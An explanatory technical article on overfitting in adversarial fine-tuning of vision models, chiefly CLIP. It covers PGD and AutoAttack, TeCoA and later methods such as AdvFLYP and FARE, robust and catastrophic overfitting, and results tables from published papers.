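# Overfitting in adversarial fine-tuning and auxiliary-branch supervision

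## How a pre-trained model is fine-tuned against attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes. The aim is to make the network robust, so that it classifies altered inputs as correctly as the originals. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training a robust network from scratch, which makes it attractive for large models, but the network tends to overfit. It becomes robust on the dataset and against the attack used in fine-tuning, gains less robustness elsewhere, and loses part of the general ability from its first training. One family of remedies adds an auxiliary branch, a second path that exists only during training. This branch is usually an unchanged copy of the original network, and its outputs serve as a reference for the network being fine-tuned. Most of the research concerns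 CLIP, a model that matches images with texts.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that a model misclassifies. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a standard network misclassify images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer could detect.

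The usual measure of "very close" for images is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation budget, written ε, caps this distance but doesn't limit how many pixels an attack may alter. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 of the range lets every value move up or down by one level. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and many tiny changes add up when each is chosen to push the model's output the same way. Other measures include the L2 (Euclidean) distance over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

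Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on what the model can withstand, because a better attack may make it misclassify more images. Most tests are "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output.

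### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The attack and the training both need a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For example, if a model given a photograph of a dog assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.2 to "horse", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the probability of "dog" rises to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36.

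The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions instead of a distribution and a label:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Let P be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the output of some reference model on the dog photograph, and let Q be the (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) above. The KL divergence is then 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.092, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the probabilities of "cat" and "horse" in Q, to give (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), leaves the cross-entropy at 0.69 but raises the divergence from P to 0.126. A penalty of this kind can therefore keep a model's probabilities close to their earlier values for the wrong classes as well as the right one.

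### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, θ the model's weights, L the loss (typically cross-entropy) and E the average over the data. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The outer loop then changes the weights to lower the loss on those altered images. Training alternates between the two, so each new batch of attacks is tailored to the model's current weights.

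If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to the image can raise the model's loss much. Nobody can check every permitted change, so the inner loop has to use a good approximation of the maximum.

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). In spite of its name, the attack climbs, since it seeks a higher loss. It starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that would raise the loss. It moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient. It then "projects": any pixel that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted value. The attack repeats this for a set number of steps:

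$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

where Π is the projection.

In an invented example, an image has two pixels with values 100 and 150, the budget is two levels, and the step is one level. The classifier has two classes, and the correct class leads the other by a margin of 2.4 − a − 0.5b + 0.6ab, where a and b are the changes to the first and second pixel. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−margin), so shrinking the margin raises the loss.

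| PGD step | Pixel values | Margin | Loss | Signs for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, 150 | 2.4 | 0.09 | up, up |
| 1 | 101, 151 | 1.5 | 0.20 | up, down |
| 2 | 102, 150 | 0.4 | 0.51 | up, down |
| 3 | 102, 149 | −0.3 | 0.85 | |

At the third step, the gradient would take the first pixel to 103, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 102. The second pixel went up at first and then came down, because the best direction for it depends on where the first pixel is. A one-step attack cannot make that correction. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that uses the whole budget in one step, would move the pixels to 102 and 152, where the margin is still 1.8 and the classification is still correct.

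To test the approximation on real networks, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations, and that networks robust to PGD would also be robust to those attacks. Their evidence was experimental and came from two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their best CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

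The procedure takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten attack steps, a single weight update takes about eleven times as much computation. For a model the size of CLIP, this is the main argument for fine-tuning rather than training adversarially from scratch. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) estimate that two epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

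### The Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack

The L2 Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack looks for the smallest change to an image that produces an error, without a fixed perturbation budget. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) describes the attack as minimising the squared distance from the original image plus a weighted term for the gap between the logits of the competing classes. Researchers also run PGD with a similar logit-gap loss instead of cross-entropy and keep its fixed budget, so a result labelled "CW" can refer to either procedure.

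*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, because weak tests had made many defences look more robust than they were. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. FAB searches for a minimal change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack uses random search and the model's output scores, without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

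Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. Cross-entropy is part of the reason. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. The PGD variant with cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.7%, while AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered it to 40.2%.

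### CLIP as a zero-shot classifier

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A contrastive loss trains the encoders to make each image's embedding more similar to that of its own text than to those of the other texts in the batch, and each text's embedding more similar to that of its own image than to those of the other images.

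To classify a picture with CLIP, the user writes a prompt for each candidate class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds the prompts, and the image encoder embeds the picture. CLIP predicts the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture embedding. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. If the similarities for "dog", "cat" and "horse" are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22, CLIP predicts "dog". To obtain probabilities, it divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, "dog" receives 95%. Without that division, the three classes would receive almost equal probabilities of 34%, 33% and 32%.

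This is called zero-shot classification because the model classifies a dataset's images without training on any of that dataset's labelled images. The class names alone define the task. The original paper tested it on more than 30 datasets. Zero-shot robustness applies the same idea to attacked images. If researchers fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and then attack it on a dataset of, for example, flowers or satellite pictures, its accuracy on the attacked images is zero-shot robust accuracy. Its accuracy on attacked ImageNet images does not count as zero-shot, because fine-tuning trained it on labelled ImageNet images.

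CLIP without any defence has almost no robustness. The attacker runs PGD through the image encoder to raise the cross-entropy over the class prompts, and a budget of 1/255 is often enough to cause a misclassification. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are vulnerable too because they often use CLIP's image encoder. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked one such model, LLaVA, at 2/255, its captioning score on the COCO dataset fell from 115.5 to 4.0.

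Fine-tuning against such attacks normally changes only the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, give the reason that the attacks they consider alter only images. Freezing the text encoder also means that the class prompts need embedding only once, and their embeddings stay fixed as targets while the image encoder changes. A user can still enter a new list of classes after fine-tuning and get the same text embeddings as before, but the fine-tuned image encoder is not guaranteed to fit the embeddings of classes that were not used in fine-tuning.

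### TeCoA, the starting point

The first adversarial fine-tuning method for zero-shot robustness was TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed it in December 2022 in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It applies the min-max objective to CLIP almost directly. The frozen text encoder embeds one prompt for each class of the fine-tuning dataset. PGD perturbs each training image so as to raise the cross-entropy over those prompts, and the outer loop updates the image encoder so that the attacked image moves towards the prompt of its true class and away from the others. Schlarmann and colleagues write the loss for an image x with label y, leaving out the temperature, as

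$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t₁ to t_K the class prompts. In spite of the word "contrastive" in its name, this is ordinary classification loss with text embeddings in place of a trained output layer. It differs from CLIP's own training, in which every image has its own text; under TeCoA all the dogs in the dataset share one prompt.

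Mao and colleagues compared fine-tuning the model's weights with visual prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns an addition to the input. Fine-tuning did better when the loss used text, and prompt tuning did better when the loss did not. They reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points over the original CLIP across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets, but clean accuracy fell markedly on datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning.

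TeCoA's original settings were light, with two PGD steps, a budget of 1/255, and ten epochs of SGD, the basic gradient method for updating weights. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that Schlarmann and colleagues later showed better results with ten PGD steps and two epochs of AdamW, which adapts the size of each update. They also trained versions at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Wang and colleagues trained TeCoA on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, compared with over 1.2 million images in ImageNet. "TeCoA" in a table of results may therefore refer to rather different models, and a new method's lead over it depends partly on which version the researchers trained for comparison.

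TeCoA now serves mainly as the baseline. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that most later methods of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP build on it by adding penalty terms, generating better adversarial images or using richer text descriptions of the training images. Wang and colleagues kept TeCoA's loss and added an auxiliary branch, with a KL term that penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. Schlarmann and colleagues dropped the labels and prompts and trained the image encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one. Xing and colleagues replaced the class prompts with a million image-text pairs from the web, the kind of data on which CLIP was first trained.

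## Overfitting to the fine-tuning data

Most methods that build on TeCoA aim to reduce overfitting, but researchers use the term for three different measurements. To tell them apart, let R(θ, D) be the robust accuracy of a model with weights θ on a set of images D, and let C(θ, D) be its clean accuracy. The original CLIP has weights θ₀. The fine-tuning dataset F has training images and test images, and H₁ to H_m are held-out datasets, which are not used in fine-tuning.

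The image gap concerns a single dataset:

$$G_{\text{image}}=R(\theta,F_{\text{train}})-R(\theta,F_{\text{test}})$$

Some gap between training and test accuracy is normal in machine learning. Robust overfitting occurs when robust accuracy falls on the test images while still rising on the training images.

The dataset gap compares what fine-tuning gained on its own dataset with what it gained elsewhere:

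$$G_{\text{dataset}}=\big[R(\theta,F_{\text{test}})-R(\theta_0,F_{\text{test}})\big]-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[R(\theta,H_j)-R(\theta_0,H_j)\big]$$

It uses gains instead of raw accuracies because datasets differ in difficulty. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on PCAM, a set of tissue scans with two classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects.

The loss of prior ability is the clean accuracy on held-out datasets that the model had before fine-tuning and has no longer:

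$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[C(\theta_0,H_j)-C(\theta,H_j)\big]$$

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it may classify new TinyImageNet images as well as those it trained on but have lost much of its ability to recognise satellite images. The term "catastrophic overfitting" is also used in two senses. Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, use it for the loss of accuracy on held-out datasets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it in its more common sense, for a failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks, and distinguishes it from robust overfitting.

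### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a deep network's accuracy on test images usually keeps improving for as long as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training a network from scratch with PGD at a budget of 8/255, and lowered the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) after 100 and again after 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the model kept improving on the attacked training images.

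The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates. For ImageNet, they continued training robust models that others had published.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
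| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The final ImageNet figure varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. Under L2 attacks, the drop ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 points on ImageNet.

Because robust accuracy begins to decline soon after a cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules. Accuracy then changed more smoothly, but it still declined, and its peak was lower. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at their peak and at the end of training, but accuracy still fell from the peak to the end.

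Early stopping worked better than any other single method tested. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored highest. With a smaller network, these weights reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best weights of the run as chosen on the test images themselves. Penalizing large weights, masking out a patch of each training image, and blending pairs of training images all gave lower robust accuracy when training ran its full length, between 44.8% and 51.2%. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with half a million extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

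The result also changed the interpretation of earlier progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked inputs, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 and seemed well ahead of plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy was 49.4%, so the published figure depended on stopping early. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and against the same attack.

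Later papers propose several causes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two main factors from the experimental literature: sharp loss landscapes, in which small changes in the weights greatly raise the loss, and memorisation of training images that the model can't learn to classify robustly. It lists early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) cites an older explanation, that robust classification needs more training images than ordinary classification. The gain from the extra CIFAR-10 images is consistent with this explanation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* links overfitting to moments when a network suddenly becomes very confident about particular training images. In its experiments, hindering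 this kind of memorisation reduced overfitting in both ordinary and adversarial training, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the two.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to CLIP. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found robust overfitting much less pronounced at 2/255. Fine-tuning of CLIP often uses 1/255 and lasts only two to ten epochs, so the effect should be mild. Wang and colleagues give only test accuracies for their finished models, which is not enough to calculate the image gap. Xing and colleagues guard against overfitting with early stopping. They measure robust accuracy after every epoch on TinyImageNet, which they don't train on, and stop when it has not improved for ten epochs.

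### What happens to CLIP on other datasets

The dataset gap and the loss of prior ability are easier to measure. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, either on clean images with the ordinary classification loss or on attacked images with TeCoA. They used ten epochs and ten-step PGD at 1/255, then tested on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. TeCoA raised mean robust accuracy across the 16 datasets from 17.38% to 26.96% but lowered mean clean accuracy from 59.98% to 46.99%. Clean fine-tuning lowered mean robust accuracy to 13.79% and mean clean accuracy to 54.76%. In their supplement, they repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 as the fine-tuning dataset.

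These means include the fine-tuning dataset, so they don't show how results on it compare with results on the other 15. The table lists the fine-tuning dataset separately and gives means for the other 15, calculated from the published figures for each dataset.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Model | Robust, same dataset (%) | Robust, 15 others (%) | Clean, same dataset (%) | Clean, 15 others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
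| TinyImageNet | Original CLIP | 0.4 | 18.5 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Clean fine-tuning | 0.4 | 14.7 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| TinyImageNet | TeCoA | 19.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original CLIP | 19.5 | 17.6 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean fine-tuning | 15.4 | 14.0 | 77.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TeCoA | 39.3 | 20.2 | 69.5 | 55.1 |

(For TeCoA's clean accuracy on PCAM after training on TinyImageNet, the main paper prints 37.89% and the supplement 54.29%. Only the second agrees with the published mean, so the table uses it.)

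When fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, TeCoA gained 18.9 points of robust accuracy on that dataset and 9.0 on the others, a dataset gap of about 10 points. When fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it gained 19.7 and 2.5 points, a gap of about 17. Much of the 2.5-point gain comes from CIFAR-10, whose small images resemble those in CIFAR-100.

The original CLIP appears in both experiments with unchanged weights, yet its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet is 56.03% in one and 59.18% in the other, so a difference of two or three points on one dataset means little. Its robust accuracy of 17.38% is also surprisingly high for a model with no defence. Xing and colleagues measured 3.06% for the same version of CLIP under ten-step PGD at the same budget, averaged over 14 datasets. On CIFAR-10, which both groups used, Wang and colleagues measured 42.18% and Xing and colleagues measured 0.77%. Wang and colleagues' attack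 was probably weaker, which makes their robust accuracies less reliable than their clean ones.

Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in clean accuracy as a sign that adversarial fine-tuning overfits. This is doubtful for TinyImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. A model that had specialised in TinyImageNet at the expense of other datasets should do better on clean TinyImageNet images, or at least no worse, but under TeCoA accuracy on them fell from 56.0% to 48.8%. This looks more like a general trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The model relies less on features that help with clean images but that an attacker can easily manipulate, which lowers its clean accuracy on every dataset, including the one it was trained on.

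Clean fine-tuning helps to separate the two effects because it specialises the model without making it robust. Clean fine-tuning on TinyImageNet lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 5.7 points. TeCoA scored a further 7.6 points lower on those datasets, and 9.8 points below clean fine-tuning on TinyImageNet itself. The additional loss from training on attacked images was therefore at least as large on TinyImageNet as on the other datasets, as would be expected if this training lowered accuracy generally.

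The CIFAR-100 results are more consistent with overfitting. TeCoA raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.1 points but lowered it on the other datasets by 4.7. Clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy on those datasets by 4.0 points, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 itself, and the attacks added less than a point.

If the loss of clean accuracy came only from making the model robust, it should also grow with the perturbation budget. When Wang and colleagues trained TeCoA on TinyImageNet at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, clean accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 48.8% to 44.5% and 40.8%, but on the other 15 datasets it rose from 46.9% to 47.0% and 50.4%. Neither explanation predicts that rise. The 13-point loss that later papers attribute to overfitting is best taken as a mixture of specialisation and accuracy lost to robustness, in proportions that depend on the dataset.

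### Drift away from the original weights

The usual explanation for both the gap and the loss is drift. Wang and colleagues argue that attacked images lie far outside the range of ordinary ones, so a model has to move further from its starting point to classify them. They tracked the relative L2 distance between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones, normally defined as

$$d(\theta)=\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_2}$$

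during training on TinyImageNet. The distance grew under clean fine-tuning and grew more under adversarial fine-tuning.

This evidence is correlational. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further and lost more clean accuracy, but the two runs also used different images. Wang and colleagues' comparison with weight interpolation is closer to a causal test, because averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models directly shortens the distance from the original weights. They describe interpolation as easing overfitting, but in their plot of robust against clean accuracy it does worse than their own method, which constrains the model's predictions. Averaging also undoes some of what the model learned about attacks, so an improvement in clean accuracy would not by itself show that distance had caused the loss.

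Some evidence suggests that the direction of the movement matters too. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder without any attacks, either on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web or on 100,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, for ten epochs at the same learning rate. Training on ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 67.2% but lowered mean accuracy on 14 other datasets from 62.0% to 60.5%. Training on the web pairs left both almost unchanged, at 59.7% and 62.1%. However, Xing and colleagues didn't publish how far the weights moved in either run, so the web pairs may just have moved them less.

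The field still works on the assumption that drift is the problem. The method in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits drift in each image's representation rather than in the weights, and adapts the limit to the image.

### Too little data

Wang and colleagues note that TeCoA's mean robust accuracy was lower after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 than on TinyImageNet (21.35% against 26.96%) and conclude that overfitting is more likely on smaller datasets. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, half as many as TinyImageNet, but it also has half as many classes and smaller images (32 by 32 pixels against 64 by 64), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of images. Clean accuracy, however, was higher after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 (55.95% against 46.99%).

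Xing and colleagues ran a better experiment with AdvFLYP, their method of fine-tuning on web pairs. They varied the number of pairs and kept the recipe fixed. Robust and clean accuracy both rose steadily with the amount of data. Between 100,000 and a million pairs, mean accuracy on 14 held-out datasets rose from 31.8% to 37.7% under AutoAttack and from 53.7% to 55.8% on clean images. This is causal evidence that more data helps, at least for this recipe. However, a larger dataset means more weight updates in each epoch, and the stopping rule counts epochs, so part of the benefit may come from longer training.

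A large dataset doesn't remove the loss of prior ability. In the same tests, fine-tuning with TeCoA on all of ImageNet still reduced mean clean accuracy from 62.0% to 51.4%.

### One prompt per class and the pre-training objective

Two further explanations concern what the model learns from each image. Xing and colleagues suspect that TeCoA's single prompt per class harms the image encoder, presumably because nothing in the loss rewards the encoder for distinguishing images within a class, such as a puppy on a beach and a greyhound on a racetrack. They claim more broadly that fine-tuning does damage when it departs from how CLIP was originally trained. They took this idea from research on clean images. In *Finetune like you pretrain: Improved finetuning of zero-shot vision models* (2022), Goyal, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP with its original contrastive loss consistently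 beat more elaborate methods, but they left the reason open.

AdvFLYP applies the principle to attacked images. Xing and colleagues drew a million image-text pairs at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web data, because CLIP's own training data is not public. They process the pairs in batches of 256 and use the contrastive loss for both the attack and the weight update:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

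Here N is the batch size, s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and text j, and τ is the temperature. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right text for an image, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for a text. The second fraction depends on every image in the batch, so changing one image affects the loss on the others. Two-step PGD at 1/255 therefore perturbs the whole batch jointly. As in TeCoA, the update changes only the image encoder.

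AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its images, texts and loss, so comparing the two directly doesn't show which of these differences matters. Several smaller experiments in the same paper help separate their effects. All figures below are means over 14 held-out datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 1/255. "Matching" means that training also penalised the target model for differing from a frozen copy of CLIP and for giving different outputs for clean and attacked images.

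| Training images | Text for each image | Loss | Matching | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class prompt | Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | No | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| ImageNet | Class prompt | Contrastive | No | 31.2 | 51.7 |
| Web, 1 million | Its own web text | Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | No | 34.9 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet | Class prompt | Cross-entropy | Yes | 33.9 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet | Generated caption | Contrastive | Yes | 36.9 | Not reported |
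| Web, 1 million | Its own web text | Contrastive | Yes | 37.7 | 55.8 |

Changing the loss alone did not help. With ImageNet images and class prompts, the contrastive loss gave slightly lower robust accuracy than TeCoA and nearly the same clean accuracy. The test puts the contrastive loss at a slight disadvantage, because that loss assumes each text in a batch belongs to one image. A random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class. The two images in such a pair have identical prompts, so the model cannot assign more than half of the probability to the prompt counted as correct.

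Changing the text as well made a clear difference. Xing and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to describe every ImageNet training picture in up to 50 words, and fine-tuned CLIP on the pictures and descriptions with the contrastive loss. The paper compares the result with PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, which matches only predictions. TeCoA with both prediction and feature matching is the fairer baseline, because the captioned version matches features too. Compared with that baseline, the captions and the contrastive loss together raised robust accuracy from 33.9% to 36.9% on the same images. Switching from captioned ImageNet to web pairs added only another 0.8 points.

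Roughly four-fifths of the improvement over the fairer baseline had already appeared with ImageNet pictures, once each picture had its own text. This suggests that captions deserve more credit than Xing and colleagues give them, since they call the gain from captions limited and credit the web data. The amount of data mattered more than either change, as going from 100,000 to a million web pairs added six points. With only 100,000 pairs, AdvFLYP was less robust than TeCoA with the same matching terms on the whole of ImageNet.

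These comparisons are interventions, so they support causal conclusions about robust accuracy, though the tables give only one figure for each setting and no spread between runs. They don't show whether the single prompt also causes the loss of clean accuracy, because Xing and colleagues report only robust accuracy for the captioned model. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) adds evidence from how the attacks are generated. Perturbations that PGD finds using plain image-text similarity may fail to fool CLIP once the comparison includes richer descriptions, and a model trained on them ends up less robust. Using detailed descriptions to generate the attacks improved robustness across 16 datasets.

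The broader claim about the pre-training objective has weaker support. Without matching terms, AdvFLYP recovered only 2.9 of the 10.7 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost, even though its training closely imitated CLIP's own. Moving closer to CLIP's original training did not always help. CLIP's training updated both encoders, but when Xing and colleagues unfroze the text encoder in the version with matching terms, robust accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. CLIP also trained with batches of about 32,000. Enlarging AdvFLYP's batches from 256 to 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, possibly because a perturbation that has to work for more images at once is harder to find.

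FARE, the label-free method of Schlarmann and colleagues, had the best clean accuracy of any method in these tests, although it abandons the pre-training objective altogether. Its mean was 59.5%, only 2.6 points below the original CLIP. FARE also trains on ImageNet pictures, so the pictures alone do not cause the large loss under TeCoA, and much of that loss must come from how the model learns from them. In Xing and colleagues' tests, though, FARE's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 21.0%, while Schlarmann and colleagues had found it just slightly below TeCoA's. FARE also makes two changes at once, dropping the labels and using the frozen CLIP's embeddings as targets, so its high clean accuracy could come from either change or from having learned less robustness.

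## Overfitting to the training attack

Adversarial fine-tuning can also fit a model too closely to one attack. Let R_A(θ, D) be the robust accuracy R(θ, D) defined earlier, measured under attack A. If T is the training attack and H is a held-out attack, the attack gap is

$$G_{\text{attack}}=R_{T}(\theta,D)-R_{H}(\theta,D)$$

Both terms use the same images, so a difference between datasets can't cause the gap. Some gap is normal because H may be the stronger attack. The gap is a sign of overfitting when it widens sharply during training or is much wider than in comparable models.

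A wide gap can have two causes. In false robustness, the model looks robust only because the training attack is too weak to find harmful perturbations within its own budget. A better search within the same budget exposes the problem. In narrow robustness, the training attack works as intended and the model does resist the changes it makes, but not changes of another size or kind. This limit shows up only when the attacker may make changes that training did not cover.

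### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest case of false robustness comes from training with one-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers use because it needs much less computation than multi-step attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD). Partway through training, a model can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises.

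FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss keeps rising in a nearly straight line from the image to the edge of the budget. Suppose that the budget is eight levels and that an image has moved t levels in the direction FGSM chooses. In an invented model, the correct class leads the others by a margin of

$$m(t)=-1+\tfrac{3}{16}(t-4)^2$$

The margin is 2 at the original image, falls to −1 at four levels and returns to 2 at eight levels. FGSM moves to eight levels in one step, where the model is still correct. PGD with steps of two levels causes an error at its first step, where the margin is −0.25. One-step training measures the loss only at the eight-level point, so it doesn't prevent the loss surface from curving this way.

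As *SORA* (2026) recounts, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse. In the example, an eight-level step starting at −4 would end at 4, at the bottom of the dip. Also in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty that keeps the gradient's direction similar across the budget.

Random starts do not always work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with two one-step methods. One starts each attack from a random point, and the other from a running average of perturbations from earlier epochs. The perturbation budget was probably 16/255, the value they give for a related test. "Best" means the weights with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10).

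| Start of the attack | Weights | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Best | 54.7 | 34.3 | 26.0 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Random | Final | 80.8 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Running average | Best | 30.8 | 25.7 | 23.1 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| Running average | Final | 88.1 | 80.0 | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

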